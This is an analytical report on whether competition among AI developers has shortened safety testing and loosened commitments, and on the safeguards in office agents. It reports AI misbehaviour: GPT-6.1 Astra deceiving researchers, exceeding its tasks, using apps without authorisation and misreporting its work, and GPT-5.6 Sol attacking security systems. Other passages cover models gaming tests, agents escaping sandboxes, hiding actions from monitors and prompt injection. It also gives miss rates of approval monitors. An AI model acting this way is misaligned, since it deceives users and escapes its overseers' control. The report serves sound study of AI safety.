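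How much safer the shared part must be depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. In the example of ten agents, separate parts each have a 5% chance of failure. If harm adds up, a shared part is better as soon as its chance of failure drops below 5%, which seems achievable if ten firms pool their testing budgets. If harm rises with the square of the number of failures, the chance has to fall below about 0.7%, so a shared part that is five times as reliable, with a 1% chance of failure, would still be worse than separate parts.

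Sharing a component makes most sense when its failures stay small and its owner can repair them quickly, as with software that turns a spreadsheet into text an agent can read. It makes less sense when one fault gives an attacker access to many companies. Attackers also have more reason to target a component used in ten products than one used in a single product, so a component's chance of failure may rise as more firms adopt it.

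Some shared weaknesses can't be fixed by any one company. Prompt injection affects every office agent, so a firm that changes models will still face it. For now, neither using a variety of models nor the promise of a single fix offers much protection.

A firm can still put its own safeguards around a shared component. Suppose all ten agents use the model with a 5% chance of a serious flaw, but each firm builds a separate sandbox that contains the resulting failure nine times out of ten. If the sandboxes fail independently, the expected number of failures drops from 0.5 to 0.05, and the chance that all ten fail together is again negligible. But if the ten firms buy the same sandbox, one hidden fault in it could let them all fail together.

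## Whether competition has shortened testing and loosened commitments

If competition weakens safety practice, we would expect a firm to spend less time testing when a rival is about to launch. It might also publish system cards late, or not at all, and loosen its commitments as rivals catch up. But faster automated tests also shorten testing, and a firm may rewrite a policy because the old one didn't work.

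Comparing similar models from one company would help to separate these causes. Suppose OpenAI tested one model for 20 days when no rival was close to a launch, and a similar model for 8 days just before an Anthropic release. If that happened at several launches, competition would be the most likely explanation. Making this comparison requires knowing when testing began and ended, but the public mostly has leaks, launch dates and the companies' explanations of their own decisions. Nearly all of this evidence concerns severe harms, because safety frameworks cover those and not lesser harms such as deleted files.

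### Launches on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released tools for managing teams of agents. One company may have hurried to match the other, but the shared date could also be a coincidence. If two companies each make 20 notable launches a year, spread at random over 250 working days, they will launch on the same day about 1.6 times a year on average (20 × 20/250).

A company that timed its launch to match a rival's may still have completed all its safety testing. Once it has finished testing, it can move an announcement forward by a day without compromising safety.

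A crowded release schedule is more likely to put pressure on testing than a single shared release date. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes OpenAI as releasing models at "breakneck speed". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and it was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. If Spataro is right that a new model takes the lead every 60 days or so, another month of testing would take up about half of a model's time in the lead. However, a firm can test several models at once, and a small update may need fewer new tests than the model before it.

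### Months, then days

The most direct report of shorter testing came from the Financial Times in April 2025. Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), says OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

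City AM also writes that the cut came as OpenAI raced to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, but this doesn't establish that the race caused the cut. An OpenAI spokesperson, asked about the story, pointed to the company's Preparedness Framework for safety, which OpenAI had updated four days after the report.

Automation may also explain the shorter testing. OpenAI's updated framework combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If software can run in hours the checks that staff used to do by hand, testing could take fewer days without dropping any checks. But automation wouldn't explain why one current tester, who was in a position to know what the automated checks left out, called the change "reckless".

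GPT-4 is also only one model, and a poor baseline if its tests were unusually long. Calendar time can mislead, since ten people working for five days do as much testing as one person working for fifty. A fair comparison would cover several models and count hours of work.

Testing has become harder for technical reasons too. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This is a reason to spend more time on tests, so it can't explain why a company would spend less. It also means that restoring the lost months of testing might reveal less than it would have in 2023.

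Anthropic's tests have also suffered from haste, but because of its own testing schedule. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required tests every three months. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the framework in October 2024, it had finished the latest round three days late. Some of the tests had left out basic techniques for elicitation, which means getting a model to show the full extent of what it can do. One such technique is to give the model several attempts and keep the best. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

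Leaving out such a technique can make a dangerous model look safe. For example, a model that succeeds at a task in 20% of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. In this case the deadline came from Anthropic's own policy, not from a rival's launch. The longer interval gave staff more time for each round of testing, but it also let a model improve for longer before anyone tested it again.

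OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes what the company tested but not how many days the testers had. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Security experts also had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system. OpenAI first said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability, and it declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September. That period of 25 days is longer than the "days" in the 2025 report, but OpenAI spent part of it building safeguards.

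Late documents are another possible sign of haste. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after it had published the model's system card. The gap could be due to launch pressure or to an ordinary backlog.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Competition can also affect what a company promises. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

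The condition about overall risk can let small increases add up. Suppose a rival releases a model with no filters, giving someone planning an attack a 10% chance of success. OpenAI then loosens its filters, which raises the chance to 11%. OpenAI might reasonably call that increase insignificant. But if four more developers reason the same way, the chance reaches 15%, even though each firm considers its own contribution insignificant. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards collectively.

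OpenAI's promise to announce any loosening of its safeguards is easier to check. It announced none in its August and September posts about Astra, and it tightened its requirements instead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. OpenAI has reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival is careless, but it applied the stricter rules to the first model it placed at the framework's highest level of danger.

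A commitment can be weak even if it doesn't mention rivals. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, welcomed the new version's clearer structure and its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. A company under pressure could therefore lower its standard of proof without changing the framework's text.

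OpenAI may change or drop the clause. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly set in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic has named competition as a reason for loosening a commitment. It used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, took this to imply that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

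Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to ease its safety restrictions reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's argument is about safety as well as sales. It expects that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its "ability to do safety research". This is a good reason to continue only if Anthropic's position near the front makes the industry safer, and every developer is likely to believe that its own position does so.

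In its announcement, Anthropic also blamed inconclusive tests, slow governments and safeguards that one company might be unable to build alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". That obstacle would remain even if Anthropic had no rivals.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
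| Pausing | Implied if safeguards fell short | Not promised, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause |
| Protecting models from theft by governments | A standard for Anthropic to meet in future | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | AI can do all the work of a junior remote researcher | AI doubles the overall rate of progress in AI |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
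| Public reporting | Mainly system cards | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, which can cover models used only inside the company |
| Safety goals | Broad standards for later models | A published list of specific goals, none of them binding |
| A rival with better safeguards | No promise to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is comparable |

Anthropic changed the research threshold just as it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old one. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace a junior researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation.

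A smaller change followed a similar pattern. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

The timing in both cases fits the idea that companies loosen commitments once those commitments become a burden, but it also fits Anthropic's explanation that the research threshold had become hard to judge. According to Williams and Freund, a third reason for the rewrite was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

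Anthropic's policy made allowances for rivals before version 3.0. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted its own clause about rivals six months later. Some readers had still taken the promise to pause as firm. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one quoted an earlier piece about commitments of this kind, in which developers promise to delay "if needed". The reader thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

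Both policies took competitors' behavior into account, so the more important change may be where Anthropic starts. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors were lax. For future safeguards, it now starts at a lower level and will go higher if others do or if it has a clear lead. Two firms that would each accept strong safeguards as long as the other had them will keep them if both start strong and loosen only when the other is lax, but neither will adopt them if both start weak and wait for the other to move. Anthropic's new promise to match better safeguards could break that deadlock, but only if another firm adopts them first.

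So far, version 3.0 has changed Anthropic's promises more than its practices. It lowered none of the existing protections, and Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause. Anthropic sets its new goals and judges its own progress on them. By April, it had met two, launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how keeping user data for different periods might improve its safeguards.

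Anthropic's explanation also calls for caution, because blaming competition conveniently puts part of the responsibility on other companies. Anthropic's changes are unusually easy to see, since it publishes a log and marked-up copies of most revisions. Stelling and colleagues found that other developers' commitments had weakened too, sometimes without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company keeps no log.

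### OpenAI stops and restarts

Four decisions at OpenAI in the summer and autumn of 2026 went the other way. Two affected reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

| Decision | What stopped or slowed | What carried on | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after the Hugging Face breach, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products | The large run restarted on 28 August; some small experiments were still on hold on 1 September |
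| Slower work on GPT-6 Astra, announced 7 August | Parts of its development and release | Training and tests that met stricter security rules | Released in September, with its most advanced hacking abilities limited to a small group of testers at first |
| Pause after a research model reached the internet in September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | Product launches | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
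| GPT-6.1 Astra held back in late September | A release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August measures to the breach and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability. It says that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power for investigating the breach alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

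OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. A rival without such monitoring could use that computing power for training.

These decisions are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which a firm never gives up time to a competitor. But OpenAI gave up less in the market for agents than the word "pause" suggests. During the 11 days in September when it had stopped training its most capable models, it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna and introduced Dots. Customers compare products already on sale, so a company that briefly stops training may lose few of them unless its next model is late.

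OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Outsiders could confirm only part of the wider clean-up. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had found other weaknesses during a trial review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

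OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. We can't tell from the length of the pause whether eleven days was enough or whether competition cut short a pause that would otherwise have lasted a month.

### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra when customers were about to get it. Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

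These faults could lead to either kind of harm. An agent that opens an application without permission and misreports what it did might expose one customer's files. The same behaviour in a model that can break into well-protected systems is a step towards loss of control.

OpenAI had good commercial reasons to hold the model back. Few companies would want an office agent that lies about its work, and the July breach had made another failure more expensive. In the earlier example of two firms deciding whether to test for another month, each chose to test when a failure would cost it enough.

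OpenAI also had something else to sell. It had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model so far, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Astra never did so, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. OpenAI lost less by withholding an update to that model than it would have by withholding its only product.

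GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October, and OpenAI released a replacement about two and a half to seven weeks after the due date, depending on which day in October it had in mind. The replacement came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI may have wanted to take attention from its rival, but it may equally have needed that long to correct the model.

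### Which cases point to competition

The cases differ in who makes the connection with competition, and each has at least one other plausible explanation.

| Case | Who or what connects it to competition | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Launches of 5 February 2026 | The timing | Chance |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Journalists relaying the Financial Times report | Automated tests |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals | OpenAI, as a condition for loosening its requirements in future | A wish to avoid restrictions that no longer reduce the overall risk |
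| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Anthropic, in statements to the press | Inconclusive tests, slow governments and safeguards that no company can yet build |
| OpenAI's return to training after 11 days | The short duration | OpenAI had made the repairs it thought necessary |
| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra | The date, just before Anthropic's stock-market debut | OpenAI had corrected the faults in GPT-6.1 |

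Anthropic is the only company in the table that says competition led it to weaken a commitment it had already made. OpenAI's clause also mentions rivals, but it describes something the company might do. The rest of the table is consistent with competition, but it would have looked much the same if the other explanation were true.

The report on OpenAI's testing deserves more weight than the launch dates because it relies on people who knew about the work. Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose testing time would fall at 80% of companies under strong competitive pressure, and at 60% of other companies because their tests had become faster. Someone who saw a 50% chance that competition was affecting OpenAI should then raise it to about 57% on learning that its testing time had fallen. If 40% of companies under pressure, but only 10% of the others, would make a cut that testers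 call reckless, learning of such a cut should raise the chance from 50% to 80%. The 80% figure depends on how well those testers represent their colleagues.

The pauses are difficult to interpret for the same reason. A security breach can force a company to stop because its systems aren't safe to run, and public scrutiny can make stopping less damaging than continuing. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and a White House official said the company had informed the administration that it would delay Astra. A firm in that position might pause however strong its rivals were. The pauses show that competition didn't outweigh every other concern, though it may still have had an effect.

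The two strongest cases both concern the contest to build more capable models, not rivalry over office agents. The Financial Times published its report in April 2025, before most office agents existed. Anthropic changed its policy six weeks after it introduced Cowork, but the competitors it had in mind were other developers of leading models. The contest over models would have put pressure on testing and commitments even if Microsoft and Salesforce had never sold an agent.

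## What competition did to safety and quality in other industries

OpenAI has always had rivals, so its record can't show how long it would have tested its models with less competition. Researchers in other fields have better comparisons. In some industries, thousands of firms do the same job, some with many rivals nearby and others with almost none. In science, some problems attract several teams and others only one.

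Competition seems to have lowered quality in protein research and vehicle testing, and possibly in credit ratings, but to have improved care in English hospitals. None of these studies measured harms as severe as those AI developers worry about. Most concern ordinary quality, though in vehicle testing the harm falls on third parties, as it often would in an attack involving an AI agent.

### Races to solve a protein

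Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins, usually by growing crystals, measuring them with X-rays and fitting a model to the data. Most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams that lose the race to publish receive 21% fewer citations. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), they tested whether racing also makes the work worse.

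Each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, comes with scores for the sharpness of the data and the fit of the model. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into a quality index. They used each protein's known features to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure, since a protein with more expected citations should attract more teams.

Proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) had about a 10% chance of a race, compared with about 6% for proteins near the bottom (the 10th). Teams working on the top proteins finished about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the quality scores follow a bell curve, that difference would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about the 24th percentile.

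Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the estimate by only about 10%, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map many different proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less to gain from being first. The quality of their structures also fell as proteins became more important, but less steeply than for other teams. Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between the two kinds of team, which is about 0.4 standard deviations.

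In the same data, however, structures that had been in a race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than those that hadn't, well within the margin of error. Hill and Stein attribute this to poor measurement, because a team may rush when it fears a rival that doesn't exist. They instead used whether a protein came from humans as a substitute measure. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were about 0.2 standard deviations worse. This supports the argument only if human proteins differ in quality for no other reason. It also implies that moving from no chance of a race to a certain one would lower quality by seven standard deviations, far outside anything in their data.

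Hill and Stein avoided some of these problems with a survey experiment that assigned the level of competition at random. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. Those told that a rival team was probably doing similar work said they would finish in 11 months, while those told they were probably alone said 17. But the first group's score for planned checks, such as repeating the main experiments, was only 3.4% lower. If people behave as they say they would, a large cut in time, like the one reported at OpenAI, can leave most of the checks in place.

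Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new crystal and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, depending on how much each structure costs and which repeats count as repairs.

### Garages that pass dirty cars

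New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test. Since garages can't offer discounts, one way they can attract customers is by passing cars that should fail. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and those who left took their repair business with them.

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other garages within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks). The pass rate rose by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points with each additional rival. About 7% of cars failed, so one more rival meant that a garage passed roughly one more of every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate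 that over the four years, competition led garages to pass at least 39,000 cars that would otherwise have failed.

Garages with more rivals might have passed more cars because the cars were cleaner, so the researchers adjusted for make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. They then looked for signs of cheating. A garage can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes before the test, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has checked itself since. The rules allowed two unset indicators in cars from the 1996–2000 model years but only one in newer cars, so this method worked better on older cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate for older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect for newer cars.

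Other comparisons fit the same explanation. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles can't lose customers, and their pass rates didn't rise when other garages were nearby. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. The threat of punishment didn't stop the cheating, even though the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

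Garages still choose where to open, and something else about crowded areas could affect both the number of garages and the pass rate, so Bennett and colleagues say their results don't definitively show cause and effect. In *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, Habte and Holm (2022) tried to address this problem in Sweden by using instruments, which are factors that change the amount of competition but shouldn't otherwise affect the results. In 22.5 million roadworthiness tests, stations in more competitive markets were again more lenient, even though Sweden had designed the market to discourage this.

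Swedish stations also competed on price, and *Deregulation, choice and competition in the motor vehicle inspection market* (Habte, 2018) found that car owners considered price when choosing a station. Fixed prices may have made leniency a more valuable way to win customers in New York, but the Swedish result suggests that leniency can grow without fixed prices.

Neither study compared more similar products with less similar ones, since all emissions tests are supposed to be the same. A study of carmakers is closer to the case of product convergence because it measured competition partly by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead. It linked stronger competition to more cheating on emissions, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The analysis accounted for prices and vehicle characteristics, but cars with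 many close substitutes may differ from other cars in ways the data don't capture.

### Bond ratings and hospital deaths

A company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay the debt. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn found that as Fitch's market share grew, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Bennett and colleagues compare this with lenient garages, because the issuers who pay for ratings want high ones, while everybody else gets less accurate information.

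This result is disputed. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings were higher for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

The main evidence that competition can improve safety and quality comes from English hospitals. A 2006 reform gave patients more choice of hospital, while the National Health Service paid hospitals fixed prices for treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many nearby alternatives with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. It found that where hospitals faced more competition, patients became less likely to die and had shorter stays, at no extra cost.

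The study's measures included deaths after heart attacks, but patients who arrive by ambulance don't choose their hospital. For choice to have saved these lives, competition for other patients would have to have improved how the whole hospital was run. City hospitals, which have the closest competitors, might also have been improving for reasons unrelated to the reform.

### What separates the cases

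When rivals can't undercut each other on price, they have more reason to offer whatever else customers value. Prices were fixed at both England's hospitals and New York's emissions-testing garages. Competition improved care at the hospitals, because patients want to survive, but it made the garages more lenient, because owners of polluting cars want to pass. Competition doesn't always improve quality even when people can see it. Scientists can look up the quality scores of a protein structure, but they still give much of the credit to the team that finishes first.

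The last two rows of the table apply the same questions to AI agents. None of the studies covered AI, so the final column in those rows is a prediction based on the comparison.

| Case | Can the buyer see quality? | Does the buyer want it? | Who bears the harm? | Is the price fixed? | Effect of competition on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, from published scores | Yes, but being first earns more credit | Later researchers and their funders | There is no price | Lower |
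| Emissions tests | Owners see only the result | Owners of dirty cars don't | People who breathe the air | In New York, yes | Lower |
| Credit ratings | Issuers see only their rating | Issuers prefer a high rating | Investors | No | Lower, but disputed |
| English hospitals | Partly | Yes | The patient | Yes | Higher |
| Agent deletes the user's files | Usually after the loss | Yes | The user | No | Probably higher |
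| Agent helps attack a third party | Rarely | Most buyers have little reason to pay for it, and attackers want the opposite | The third party | No | Probably lower |

The case of the deleted files most resembles that of the hospitals, because the customer suffers from poor quality and wants to avoid it. But AI firms, unlike the English hospitals, set their own prices, so a firm could spend less on testing and use the savings to undercut a more careful rival.

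Emissions testing is a closer comparison for an agent that helps with an attack. When a filter blocks a request for a hacking tool, the user can try another provider, just as a driver whose car fails the test can try another garage. Some of those users are attackers, but others are security staff with a legitimate reason to ask. A firm that loosens its filter may win business from both groups, while the attacks harm third parties.

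### Where the comparison breaks down

The owner of a polluting car gains directly when a garage falsely passes it. Most companies that buy an office agent gain nothing from one that will attack strangers. They might still dislike a safeguard that slows their work or blocks harmless requests, so competition could weaken it, but the pressure is probably less direct than it is on a garage. AI developers are also far more visible than a local garage, and a breach can damage their standing with customers, investors and governments at once.

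Detecting such effects can require a lot of data. Bennett and colleagues could detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point at the garages because they had 28 million tests. Severe harms from AI are much rarer. Suppose competition doubled the annual chance of one from 1% to 2%. The chance of seeing none in ten years would fall only from 90% to 82%, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that competition had not made the industry more dangerous.

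The comparison with the protein race has its own limits. Only one team can be first to publish a structure, while a firm that launches its office agent late can still win customers. A developer can also often fix faulty software much faster than a biologist can grow a new crystal. A user with a backup can recover deleted files, but a later update can't undo an attack that has already hurt someone.

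## What safeguards the products carry and whether buyers reward them

The studies of hospitals and garages suggest that competing firms will protect their customers better than they protect strangers. The documentation for office agents allows a partial test, because it describes which actions need approval, where an agent runs and what an administrator can switch off.

### Three office agents

When an employee asks Copilot Cowork to reply to a customer's email, the employee sees a preview and has to approve it before the agent sends it. Microsoft's *Application card* calls approval the product's "primary safety mechanism". The employee can choose "Don't ask again", but the prompts return in the next conversation.

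By default, ChatGPT carries out low-risk actions in connected apps without asking, and may ask about riskier ones or refuse them, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. OpenAI lists sending an email as an action that may need extra review. For many apps, a company can also let ChatGPT read information but not change it, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

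Claude Cowork lets users approve actions themselves, leave the decision to an automatic check, or skip approval. According to the October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the automatic check was about to become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On Enterprise plans, most new tasks still start with manual approval. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* gives further details.

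| | Claude Cowork | Copilot Cowork | ChatGPT with connected apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves actions by default | An automatic check, under the October change; the user on Enterprise plans | The user, for sending, posting, scheduling and changing files | Nobody for low-risk actions; the user may have to approve riskier ones |
| Where the agent works | A temporary environment on Anthropic's servers for most new tasks; the user's own screen during computer use | Microsoft's cloud; the user's own browser for web tasks | OpenAI's cloud, for agents such as Dots |
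| Limits on connectors | In organisations, members approve changes for each task unless an owner relaxes the rule | Administrators choose the plugins and who can use them | Administrators choose the apps and, for many of them, the actions |
| Defences against prompt injection | Training, scanning of incoming content, checks on actions | Filters, approval prompts and tests with hidden instructions | Testing and monitoring; a Lockdown Mode that restricts network features for chosen staff |
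| Records for administrators | Session records and a stream of events | Microsoft's audit log | Logs for Enterprise and Edu customers |
| Source | Anthropic; Anthropic | Microsoft; Microsoft | OpenAI; OpenAI; OpenAI |

Administrator controls, logs and inherited permissions have become common. Inherited permissions stop an agent from opening anything its user couldn't open, and AI Central reports that Salesforce's AIforce uses them. But they don't stop a prompt injection from leaking a file that the user is allowed to read.

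A sandbox also has limits. Cowork's network restrictions don't apply to connectors, so an agent tricked by the receipt with the hidden instruction might still send the folder from a connected email account. When Claude operates the user's screen directly, there is no sandbox, and the usual prompt before a permanent deletion doesn't apply. Copilot Cowork avoids the deletion risk in OneDrive and SharePoint because it can't delete files there.

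Microsoft and Anthropic have each adopted part of the other's design. Spataro had criticised Anthropic for running Cowork on the user's computer, but since 6 October new Cowork tasks on individual plans have run in the cloud. Microsoft's agent can now use the Edge browser on the user's machine, with accounts the user has signed in to.

The largest customers often get the strictest defaults. Anthropic keeps cloud sessions off for Enterprise customers until an owner turns them on, but has them on by default for Team customers. OpenAI generally disables new apps by default for Enterprise and Edu customers and enables them for Business customers. Large buyers may have demanded stricter defaults, or the firms may expect them to have staff who can turn features on.

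Google also leaves much of the work to administrators. In Gemini Enterprise, they write and apply the rules for Model Armor, Google's tool for screening prompts and responses, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*. If the screening stops working, the product blocks all requests unless the customer has chosen otherwise, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*.

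### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users had stopped paying attention.

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

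Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the check had allowed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers worked in a practice environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer with a real database. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. Even so, people would have to do more than six times as well on real projects to match the automatic check.

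Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because it contains more to disagree with. A product that asks less often, about larger decisions, might get more careful answers.

Frequent prompts also make it impossible to leave an agent working alone. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 would each interrupt the user, taking two hours in total at ten seconds a prompt.

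Many users prefer to turn permission prompts off. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which lets it do almost anything.

### A model in place of the user

Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by having a second model decide whether to approve requests. Anthropic introduced its version in March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex a month later. OpenAI may have copied the idea or come to it through the same complaints. In the example of 10,000 actions, Auto-review approves 713 of the 720 requests and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asks the user in the other three.

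Anthropic's check is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. An agent therefore can't use its explanations to get an action approved, the way Claude Mythos 5 would have with the monitor that read its reasoning.

The check works in two stages, and Anthropic has published what each one gets wrong:

| | Harmless actions blocked, per 10,000 | Dangerous actions missed |
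|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 850 | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 40 | 17% |

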